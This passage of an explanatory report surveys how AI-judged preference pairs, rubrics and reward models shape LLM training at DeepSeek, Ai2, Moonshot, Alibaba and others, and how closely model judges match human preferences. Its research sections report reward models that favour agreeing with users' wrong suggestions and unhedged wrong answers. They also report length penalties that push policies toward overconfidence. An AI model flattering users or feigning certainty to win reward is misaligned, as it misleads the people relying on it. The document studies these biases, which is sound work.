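| The same, with weak models added and the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Large model over small model, no judge | 57.6 | 49.5 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs combined | 60.4 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Replacing the judge and the generators with better ones didn't raise the average. Ai2 thinks the new generators were all so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. Results improved once Ai2 deliberately made the rejected responses worse. DeepSeek did something similar for R1 by using a threshold to filter out pairs without a clear difference.

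The combined data did best, and Ai2 concludes that the two kinds of pairs complement each other. But most of the advantage over the unjudged pairs alone comes from BBH, where the combination gained 17.4 points. It gained an average of about one point on the other eight benchmarks. The gains on IF-Eval and AlpacaEval suggest that a judge helps most with following instructions and conversation.

Curci and colleagues found a larger advantage for judged data. They took a dataset in which a judge had chosen between responses from many models. For comparison, they had fixed pairs of models respond to the same prompts and always marked the larger model's response as preferred. Training a small Olmo 2 model on the judged data raised its average score across four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training it on the fixed-pair data lowered that score by 0.14 points on average. Six other models also did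 better with the judged data.

Their explanation is that the student can learn to recognize the generator instead of the quality. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature in a share p_c of its responses and the rejected model uses it in a share p_r. Someone who sees only that feature can guess the label with an accuracy of

accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of responses and the small one in 30%, guessing from bullet points alone picks the chosen response 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. With a varied pool of models, a given habit appears in the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others.

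The data fit this account. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting scored 0.83 at telling chosen from rejected responses for one pair of models and 1 for another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. During training, students learned to rank the fixed pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the judged pairs, but they did no better on benchmarks. When Curci and colleagues used nine generators without a judge, three of four students did better than with the average fixed pair, though still much worse than with the judged data.

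These results don't refute Ai2's. Curci and colleagues trained models without long chains of thought and generated the responses with reasoning turned off. The difference between a 32B and a 0.6B model's reasoning, by contrast, may be too large for formatting to obscure. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied such reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta*, training an 8B reasoning model on pairs in which a 7B model's mathematics solutions were preferred to a 3B model's. The gains matched those from training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, sorted by whether the answer was right.

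Lee and colleagues then tested whether the student model was learning from the correctness of the answers. They made pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect solutions, all generated by one model. The student's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning steps matters more than the answer. This may be true, since training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in step-by-step coherence worked as well as using all 16,500. But the gains from reversed labels could also mean that some of the improvement comes from DPO training in general and has little to do with which response is better.

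### Kimi K2 as its own judge

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a non-reasoning model, in July 2025 and built a reasoning model, K2 Thinking, on top of it later that year. In training K2, Moonshot used rule-based rewards for tasks such as mathematics and code. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, K2 acted as both the policy and the judge, which Moonshot calls the critic.

Moonshot first trained K2 to act as a critic by fine-tuning it on "a mixture of open-source and in-house preference datasets", as quoted in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025). During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote several responses to each prompt, and the critic compared them in pairs to produce a ranking, which was used as the reward.

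The critic compared responses using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. According to centron's *Kimi K2 Post-Training*, the core criteria were clarity, conversational fluency and objective interaction. Other rules prohibited responses from opening with praise or justifying themselves, since these are easy ways to get a judge to prefer a response. The overview *Kimi K2* also mentions rubrics that people wrote for particular kinds of prompts.

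Moonshot continues to train the critic during reinforcement learning so that it keeps up with changes in the policy, a process that *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) calls closed-loop refinement. The new training data come from the policy's own attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards. If one attempt at a programming problem passes the tests and another fails, the two attempts form a preference pair that the critic can learn from, without any human or model judge. The critic therefore trains on the policy's latest style of writing, and the verifiable rewards correct it when it prefers a wrong answer.

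This ties the critic's judgments to rules where rules exist. It is less clear how much it helps the critic judge a condolence letter. Learning to spot a failing program may make the critic more careful in general, but no test can correct its taste, so developers have to rely on the written rubrics for that.

*RLVP* (2026) gives a reason for caution about having a model judge its own outputs. It trained models to avoid breaking rules while doing a task, and compared a programmed check with a critic that was the same model as the policy. The critic caught every violation that the program caught, but also flagged about 6% of the cases that were fine. Training with the program worked every time, whereas training with the critic had no effect. Freezing the critic gave the same result, so the problem was the false alarms rather than changes in the critic during training.

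Comparing responses within a group magnifies the effect of a 6% error rate. If none of 16 responses breaks a rule, a critic that wrongly flags 6% of responses will flag at least one of them about 63% of the time. A method like GRPO then pushes the policy away from a response that broke no rule. However, *RLVP* tested absolute judgments of violations, while K2's critic makes relative judgments against a rubric and is regularly corrected using verifiable tasks. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a judge needs some such safeguard when it is the same model as the policy than that K2's version fails.

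### Judges that reason before they score

R1's reward model can't work through a calculation or check a claim before it scores a response, and it gives no reasons for a developer to inspect. A generative reward model, by contrast, is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict or score. DeepSeek's V3 did this when it labeled R1's preference pairs, but the reward model was trained only on the verdicts.

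RM-R1, a family of judge models that academic researchers published in May 2025, learns to compare responses well. It first classifies a request as reasoning or conversation. For a reasoning problem, it solves the problem itself before comparing two responses. For conversation, it writes a rubric suited to the request and applies it. Its developers first fine-tuned it on assessments by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the response labeled as better in the preference data. Because its choice can be checked against the label, a judge can learn to reason in the same way as a model learns mathematics, but it also learns to agree with bad labels.

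DeepSeek had published a similar design a month earlier. Its judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes principles for each request, critiques the responses against them and scores each response. Because the judge's assessment varies each time, DeepSeek can sample several and combine the scores, and accuracy rises with the number of samples. An ordinary reward model can't use extra computation this way because it gives the same score every time.

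By the release of DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, DeepSeek had replaced R1's helpfulness reward model with a generative reward model in its main line of models. The generative reward model scores responses to each general prompt against a rubric specific to that prompt. DeepSeek still uses rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. It kept GRPO but merged its separate rounds of reinforcement learning into one, so it now mixes general prompts with reasoning problems instead of adding them in the last 400 steps.

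The main drawback of a judge that reasons is the computation it requires. The judge may write hundreds or thousands of tokens about each response, and the policy may produce millions of responses. A later section covers whether a judge that reasons is also harder to fool.

### What rubrics add

*DR Tulu* (2025) trained a model to write long research reports, using rubric scores as the reward. Each question has its own weighted criteria. A judge gives the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the weighted results are combined into the final score.

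For a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller, the rubric might give a weight of 3 to stating the correct dose, 2 to warning about liver damage and 1 to plain language. A response that states the dose, hints at the danger and uses a lot of jargon would earn 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 of 6 possible points. A developer can see from the separate scores that the warning was weak, which an overall preference wouldn't show, and can change the weights if they seem wrong. The judge's task is also easier, because it answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Judges in Zarei and colleagues' experiment similarly became less sensitive to order when they assessed one criterion at a time.

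Programs can also check some of the criteria in a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels each criterion as verifiable or "fuzzy". If a response has to contain a particular time or choose a particular option, a program extracts that time or option and compares it with the target. A model judge grades only the criteria that require an understanding of language. A single response can therefore receive rewards from both rules and a judge, whereas R1's training chose between them by type of prompt.

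Training results depend on the quality of the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compared four sources of rubrics for training the same research model: people who wrote general rubrics, GPT-5, a generator trained through fine-tuning, and a generator trained through reinforcement learning based on human preferences. Rubrics from the generator trained with reinforcement learning gave the best results on every dimension of the benchmark. So rubrics don't remove the need for preference data. Here, human preferences determined which criteria the judge applied.

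### Human preferences in Qwen3

Alibaba's Qwen team kept a more traditional reward model for Qwen3 (April 2025). The team trained the larger models in four stages: fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, fine-tuning to combine reasoning with ordinary chat, and general reinforcement learning. The last stage covered more than 20 kinds of tasks and used three sources of reward.

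Rules checked things like format and explicit instructions. Where a reference answer existed, an older Qwen model scored the response against it, which avoids failing a correct answer because of its wording. For open-ended requests without a reference, a reward model trained on human preference data gave each response a single score. This last method is classic RLHF applied to a reasoning model. Human preference data costs more to collect than DeepSeek's AI labels, but it doesn't depend on the judgments of a single model.

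Scores on competition mathematics and programming fell slightly over the last two stages. The Qwen team attributes the drop to training on a wider range of tasks, and accepted it to make the model more versatile.

The human preferences used to train Qwen3 also indirectly influenced Olmo 3 Think and SmolLM3. Both projects always used the responses of Qwen3's 32B model, which had gone through this general stage, as the chosen ones, without having a judge compare them with the rejected responses.

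### What developers disclose

These designs come mostly from organizations that release their models' weights, but these organizations differ in how much else they share. Ai2 publishes its preference pairs, so anyone can inspect them or retrain on them. Alibaba describes its reward model in a few sentences and doesn't release the human preferences used to train it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about their current models. They publish long reports on how their models behave in safety tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic also publish the principles they want models to follow. They generally don't say how many preference labels they use, how many of those come from people, which model acts as judge or how much weight its reward gets. Some of the most specific information comes from papers on a single method, such as deliberative alignment, or from disclosures of mistakes, such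 as OpenAI's report that graders had accidentally read chains of thought. That report confirms that OpenAI uses learned graders in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't give enough detail to compare OpenAI's recipe with the ones below.

| Model and stage | Who writes the responses | Who judges | Pair or score | How the signal reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, helpfulness | Undisclosed | DeepSeek-V3 | Pair | Reward model, then GRPO |
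| Olmo 3 Think, preference stage | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | No one; the larger model wins | Pair | DPO |
| Olmo 3 Think, chat prompts in reinforcement learning | The policy | Qwen3 32B | Score | Directly as the reward, with a modified GRPO |
| SmolLM3, reasoning mode | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | No one; the larger model wins | Pair | APO |
| Kimi K2, subjective tasks | The policy | K2's own critic, using rubrics | Pair | Ranking becomes the reward |
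| Qwen3, open-ended requests | The policy | Reward model trained on human preferences | Score | Directly as the reward |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, general tasks | The policy | Generative reward model, with a rubric for each prompt | Score | Directly as the reward, with GRPO |

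## How much control over style do the pairs give?

Preference pairs can make a model's writing shorter, plainer or more conversational, but they give much less control over how far the change goes and what else changes with it. The reward model learns from every difference that tends to separate chosen from rejected responses, including those the developer never thought about.

### How a difference becomes a style

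A developer who wants warmer condolence letters can tell the judge to prefer warmth, supply candidates that vary in warmth, and drop pairs in which the warmer letter also differs in some unwanted way. These steps affect style by changing which traits are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. The reward model won't learn to favor a trait that is equally common in both. For example, if no candidate letter mentions a memory of the deceased, it can't learn from the pairs that a good letter might mention one.

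The pairs often teach a model which way to change its style but not how far. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, training on pairs in which three headings beat two produced a model that wrote 81. To teach a middle value such as three headings, a developer needs some pairs in which three beat two and others in which three beat five.

### What the word "concise" does

The instruction to consider concision in DeepSeek's judging prompt came from Arena-Hard. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, shows that this instruction constrains length only weakly. In its experiment, GPT-4 Turbo scored answers from models that had been given extra instructions about style.

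| Extra instruction | Llama 3.1 70B: tokens | Score | Gemini 1.5 Flash: tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 729 | 78.6 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 1,035 | 80.0 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 808 | 68.2 |
| As much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 793 | 74.5 |
| No markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 574 | 61.7 |

Llama's detailed answers were 38% longer than its usual ones and scored nine points higher, even though the judge's prompt called for concision. But, as in Arena's test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, length alone didn't raise scores. Gemini's chatty answers were also longer than usual but scored ten points lower. The prompt also includes an instruction to look for missing information, which favors longer answers, so it doesn't determine how long an answer should be.

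When the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting, Llama's detailed answers scored slightly lower than its usual ones, 39.8 against 41.7. The adjustment removes credit for all extra length, even when it adds useful information, so the lower score doesn't show that the judge was wrong to prefer the detailed answers.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured how much the judge's criteria matter. She had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, then replaced the usual criteria, which include concision, with a set that put accuracy first. The outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) changed on 26.9% of prompts, but it also changed on 21.2% when she reran the original setup unchanged. With the noise in both setups accounted for, the new criteria raised the rate of changed outcomes by only 6.7 percentage points.

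The new setup also dropped the step in which the judge writes its own answer, so the criteria may not account for all of that difference. Every prompt was about coding or mathematics, where correctness probably decides most comparisons whatever the instructions are. Criteria about tone could matter more for letters and stories.

Instructions matter most when the judge has only a weak preference. When the judge's average preference was at most "slightly better", changing the instructions altered more outcomes than noise did, by 19 to 23 percentage points across seven alternative setups. For stronger preferences, the difference was 8 to 10 points. DeepSeek's threshold probably removed many of the weaker preferences, so the wording of the prompt had less effect on most of the remaining pairs.

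A judge may also not follow the criteria it receives. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), scores on individual criteria explained 74% of the variance in overall verdicts when GPT-4o mini was the judge, but only 10% when DeepSeek-R1-32B was. The rest could come from unstated preferences or noise. In either case, editing the criteria would change only part of what decides the verdict.

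### Why matching lengths doesn't settle length

DeepSeek also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses comparable, which partly works against the instruction to be concise. Even if V3 had followed that instruction and usually picked the shorter response, matching the lengths would have left a dataset that favored neither short nor long responses overall.

Even so, the reward model can still use length. Suppose chosen responses are more detailed than rejected ones but no longer, and that detail and length have a correlation of 0.5 across the pairs. If we measure both in standard deviations and assume normal distributions, the best linear reward is proportional to

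reward = detail − 0.5 × length

A response that is one standard deviation longer usually has half a standard deviation more detail. The effects of length and detail on reward then cancel, so length appears neutral on average. But the policy can depart from this pattern and raise its reward, either by giving the same detail in fewer words or by writing longer answers with more detail than is usual for their length. Answers could therefore become shorter or longer, depending on which is easier to learn.

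Attempts to remove length bias can also overcorrect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer. The correct answers averaged about 171 words before padding and about 477 after. Padding shouldn't affect how often a reward model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one. The oldest of the five models favored padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, penalized them and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

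DeepSeek balanced length across the whole dataset, which could still leave a length bias among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, examined a published method that corrects a reward model's scores for length after training. On prompts from AlpacaEval, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all responses. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favored shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so this is the bias that would affect training. DeepSeek balanced the data instead of correcting the scores, so the result may not carry over exactly.

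### The style of R1's reasoning

The pairs had little direct influence on how R1's chain of thought reads, because the helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer. DeepSeek shaped the reasoning with examples, filters and a rule.

R1-Zero usually wrote "we" in its reasoning or avoided the first person. DeepSeek believed that users would find the reasoning more intuitive and engaging if it resembled a person's thoughts. So human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style for the cold-start data, and a language model rewrote more, using their versions as examples. The finished R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero did.

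V3 wrote chains of thought for some of the general examples in the later fine-tuning stage, using short paragraphs, a natural tone and no markdown. Each had to start by considering the user's situation, including unstated needs. DeepSeek removed chains of thought from the reasoning examples if they mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks.

Fine-tuning on examples sets such traits more predictably, because the model learns to imitate a style that the developer can inspect. It also influenced R1's final answers, so their style doesn't come from the preference pairs alone. V3 wrote the answers for the cold-start data under instructions to be clean and concise and to avoid colloquial language.

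DeepSeek acknowledges that the first-person voice may lead users to trust R1 more than they should. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the vivid reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's design choices and doesn't show that the model has human-like intelligence. For example, a user may read "Wait, let me check that" as a sign of care, though part of the phrasing comes from examples chosen to sound natural.

To limit language mixing, DeepSeek relied on its rule-based reward for the share of words in the right language. It tested this reward on a seven-billion-parameter model it had trained on R1's outputs. The reward kept language consistency stable during reinforcement learning, whereas without it the model's reasoning became steadily more mixed. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward and coding scores were slightly lower, which DeepSeek accepted because people find the resulting reasoning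 easier to read.

This is closer control than the pairs gave over answer length. The reward measures the desired trait directly and can't exceed 1, so the policy can't earn more once its language is fully consistent. But coding performance still changed along with the trait DeepSeek targeted. The rule also didn't solve the problem for languages outside the training data, so R1 may still reason and answer in English when a user writes in a language other than Chinese or English.

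### Other traits that reward models favor

Fein and colleagues also found several biases unrelated to length. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some responses. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it had this hedge. When only the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy with these rewards would encourage it to sound certain whether or not it was right.

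The reward models also favored agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model could judge correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the response that agreed with that suggestion in 24 to 63% of cases.

Finally, rewards varied with how much a response resembled the writing of particular language models. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured whether it assigned a response a higher probability than the other models did, and compared this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. This fits Curci and colleagues' explanation that training can teach a model to recognize a response's author instead of judging its quality.

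Some of these biases were easy to reduce. To correct for length, the researchers ran long and short correct answers through the reward model and averaged its internal activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that roughly represents length. They then removed that direction from the activations h of any new response:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

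The same method reduced the bias against hedging and some of the models' preference for answers in certain positions in a list. Removing all three directions at once lowered average accuracy on a general reward model test only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Trying to correct the bias toward agreeing with the user didn't work. Making a reward model less likely to accept wrong suggestions also made it less likely to accept right ones, or caused other losses. The team thinks resemblance to particular models is similarly hard to separate from quality. Most of these tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show how large each bias is for letters or advice.

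### When a length penalty changes more than length

A developer can correct one bias and strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 600 steps, using one of the strongest public reward models, and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

*Training Reasoning Models to Be Helpful and Harmless with AI-Generated Preference Pairs* reports training four models with different random seeds for each of three values of the length penalty λ (0, 4 and 8). At λ = 8, a response lost 8 points for every 100 tokens.

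| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the probability that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and the measured tendency to give in to users didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

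The rise in confidence makes sense given what Fein and colleagues found. Hedges add length and reward models score them lower, so dropping them is an easy way to shorten an answer. The reason for the large drop in TriviaQA accuracy is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to training pressure moving from length to confidence, but shorter answers may also have left out intermediate steps that helped the model recall a fact.

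A length penalty could also affect flattery. Eight models gave 14,375 responses to people whom other readers had judged to be at fault in the conflicts they described. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so rewarding short answers in that setting might also reward telling people they were right.

### Why a fixed benchmark can't show the shift

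Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. They check whether it still ranks good responses above bad ones and no longer favors long ones. But the policy writes its own responses, and what it writes after training depends on what it was likely to write before:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a policy writes long hedged answers 80% of the time, short hedged answers 18% of the time and short blunt answers 2% of the time. If a length penalty eliminates the long answers and the two short kinds get the same reward, 90% of the remaining answers are hedged. If another policy starts with 2% short hedged answers and 18% short blunt ones, the same reward makes 90% of its answers blunt. The reward model gets the same benchmark score in both cases, because the benchmark doesn't include either policy's answers.

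Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy. The correction succeeds in the first case, improves quality but shifts another trait in the second, shifts another trait without improving quality in the third, and lowers quality in the fourth. No test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish the four cases, even if it includes the true quality of every response.

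They propose testing the responses that the corrected reward produces. A developer can run a short round of reinforcement learning, or generate many responses per prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. The developer then compares the results with those from the uncorrected reward, measuring at least quality, length, confidence and agreement with the user. The team recommends repeating the test with two or more starting policies. None of the 30 published works on reducing bias that they surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift.

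The remedy detects changes only in the traits the developer measures. It also requires a trustworthy measure of quality. Accuracy can serve for factual questions, but nothing comparable exists for a condolence letter.

### A judge for Indian languages

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, October 2026), a report from the Indian company Gnani.AI, shows how much can change when a policy trains against a judge. The team collected pairs of responses in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. For each pair, two models wrote one response each, and Google's Gemini Flash labeled 98,327 pairs. The team used these pairs, with other data, to train a judge that writes an assessment before it scores and ranks two responses. The judge did well on a public benchmark, but the team didn't compare it with the preferences of people who speak these languages.

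The team then used the judge to train a model they had already trained on verifiable tasks. For each prompt, the model generated 16 responses, which the team arranged in a ring so that the judge compared each one only with its two neighbors. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appeared first in one comparison and second in the other, which helped cancel position bias.

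The model improved by 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 points on a test of general knowledge, but it lost 24 to 38 points on tasks that require a short answer copied from a passage. It found the right answer about as often as before, but put it in a full sentence. The score for these tasks, F1, combines the share of the response's words that are in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that are in the response. If a correct three-word answer comes with nine extra words, the first share is 25% and the second is 100%, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.4. A full sentence may still be better in conversation.

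The loss in translation was more serious. When the task called for English, the share of responses in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the original text instead of translating it. Raj and colleagues' general explanation is that training doesn't reliably preserve unrewarded behavior. However, the reward did include a term for consistent script, which could have discouraged translation into English if it favored the prompt's script. The team doesn't isolate the cause.

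The judge never saw the model's reasoning, so its length drifted, and the team tried three ways to control it:

- A bonus for the shortest reasoning reduced the average from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores rose. Some response in every group is the shortest, so a bonus like this keeps pushing the length down.
- A target length with penalties on both sides still shortened the reasoning by 60% and cost more than 25 points on AIME, the mathematics competition.
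- The design they kept has no effect below a generous limit and penalizes only reasoning that exceeds it.

They also tried replacing 30% of the prompts with problems that a program could check. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all 16 attempts get the same result is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, there is about a 44% chance that every answer in a group will be correct. Such groups give GRPO nothing to compare, so the training system discarded them. This removed 35 to 49% of the groups with checkable problems but none of the judged ones, since the judge always produced a ranking. The intended 70:30 mixture of judged to checkable problems became roughly 80:20, and the team stopped the run after 30 steps. They suggest choosing problems that the policy solves only some of the time.

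Distillation worked better. The judge-trained model wrote responses and was trained toward the probabilities its earlier version gave to possible next tokens at each point. This recovered 81% of the losses on the six benchmarks that had declined, and translation returned to about its previous level. The model kept all of its gain in general knowledge and about three quarters of its gains in coding and mathematics.

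The prompts for this repair were mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with no translation or short-answer tasks. Raj and colleagues therefore attribute the repair to the earlier model's probabilities, which reflect its habits on any kind of text. But distillation also lowered scores on abilities that didn't need repair, by 2.6 points on IF-Eval and 4.8 points on school mathematics in Indian languages.

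## How closely do a model judge's preferences match people's?

Averaged over many requests, a good model judge agrees with people nearly as often as people agree with one another. Agreement is highest when one response is clearly better or the criterion is precise. It is lowest on matters of taste, where people often disagree and model judges can be almost unanimous.

### How often people agree with one another

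On MT-Bench, with ties left out, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked the same winner as people 85% of the time. Two people picked the same winner 81% of the time, so no judge could agree with everyone.

People who guessed at random would still agree on about half of such pairs, so researchers often report a measure that corrects for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

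*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that people agreed with each other on 82.7% of MT-Bench judgments, but that their alpha was only 0.478, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Every model judge it tested had a lower alpha. Qwen 3 came closest, agreeing with people on 71.9% of judgments with an alpha of 0.426, while DeepSeek-R1 had 66.8% and 0.385. GPT-4 agreed with people only 67.1% of the time, compared with 85% in Zheng and colleagues' study, perhaps because the two studies treated ties differently.

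Agreement also depends on the question being asked. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters decided whether a response broke a specific rule about undesirable behavior. They agreed with each other 88.9% of the time and with the model judge 86.7% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed with each other only 56% of the time. The judge matched the majority's choice 72% of the time.

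That last result seems to show that the judge predicts people better than they predict each other, but a majority is easier to agree with than an individual. Suppose each person picks the more popular argument with probability p. Two people then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 56% when p is about 0.67. A person with this p would agree with the majority of a large group 67% of the time, so most of the judge's apparent lead comes from comparing it with a majority.

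He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made the comparison fairer. They left out one human rater at a time, measured how well that person agreed with the median of the others, and compared this with how well the judge agreed with the group's median. They used three existing datasets in which people had rated summaries of code, descriptions of code changes, and the readability of code. Overall, the best judge from each original study showed lower agreement than the left-out person. Three much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than those judges.

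### Training on AI labels and on human labels

A judge that sometimes disagrees with people could still produce labels good enough for training. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this at Google by training one policy on human preferences and another on AI preferences for the same task. The largest PaLM 2 model supplied the AI labels, and the policies were small PaLM 2 models. People then evaluated the results.

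| Task and measure | Fine-tuning only | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the fine-tuned model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the fine-tuned model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful dialogue. Adjusted for length, these figures were 47% and 50%. AI labels did about as well as human labels for helpfulness and clearly better for harmlessness.

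The paper doesn't explain the advantage in harmlessness. One possible reason is that the human labels were noisy, since Bai and colleagues collected them from crowdworkers with whom they often disagreed.

The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human preferences than those trained on human labels. For helpfulness, they ranked 67.8% of unseen human-labeled pairs correctly, compared with 76.0%. But the unseen pairs came from the same dataset as the human training labels, so the models trained on human labels may have scored higher partly because they learned the habits of particular raters, which wouldn't help the policy please new evaluators.

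Lee and colleagues also report that the AI judge agreed with people on 78% of pairs of summaries, slightly above the estimated 73 to 77% agreement between people. This comparison favors the judge, because the researchers kept only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the policies were not reasoning models and the reward models were set up for responses of at most 128 tokens. An overall win rate can also hide a weakness. In *HRLAIF* (2024), a model trained on ChatGPT's labels won more human comparisons than before, but the labels were less accurate for some kinds of tasks, so the reward model judged the correctness of responses poorly.

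### Why developers still choose AI labels

The simplest reason to use a model judge is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, GPT-4 could label a pair of summaries in both orders for $0.06, while a human label cost $0.67. At those rates, labeling 66,000 pairs, the number DeepSeek used, would cost about $4,000 with GPT-4 and $44,000 with people. DeepSeek's costs would differ because its responses were longer and V3 judged each pair four times.

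A model also applies the same instructions to every pair, whereas groups of people can use a scale differently. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired raters through two companies. Raters from one company usually rated one response clearly better, while those from the other chose ratings near the middle of the scale much more often. The two groups worked on different prompts, so the companies' training may not be the only cause of the difference.

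More consistent labels aren't necessarily closer to people's preferences. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 verdicts, each based on a separately sampled explanation, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the sampling temperature. They suspect that random sampling produced worse explanations. Agreement rose with the size of the judge, from 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2 model to 73.8% for the next size and 78.0% for the largest.

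### What people added to 26 million pairs

AI labels also make very large datasets possible. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and used a small amount of human work to decide which ones to trust.

Annotators first verified a core set of pairs. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The team trained a reward model, found the human-verified pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from the unverified data. Several language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The team then processed the rest without further human work. It kept 26 million pairs.

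The resulting reward model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the smaller model chose the preferred response 77.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o.

To measure what people contributed, the team repeated the first round with different kinds of curation. Pairs that only language models had checked raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while pairs that people had checked raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labeled examples improved their curation by 0.9 points.

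When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score only slightly, from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had notes on what the user was likely to want, and 74.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. Much of the benefit therefore came from careful checking rather than from an instinct for what people like. Several of the benchmarks test correctness, which such checking helps with most.

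The team ran these ablations only on the first round and acknowledges that its language models may have been weak judges. Still, the results are a warning for any developer who relies on a model judge alone. In another test, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the small starting dataset.

### Preferences in Chinese

In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI preference labels for Chinese text. They had people label about 38,000 comparisons and GPT-4o label about 332,000, then trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on each set. They tested the models on new comparisons labeled entirely by people, including responses to real users' requests.

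On these requests, the model trained on human labels ranked 82.3% of pairs correctly. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels ranked 74.3% correctly, despite having almost nine times as many comparisons. The first model had an advantage because people had labeled its training data and the test data by the same procedure. But it also did better on RewardBench, an English benchmark from another team, scoring 89.7% against 82.2%.

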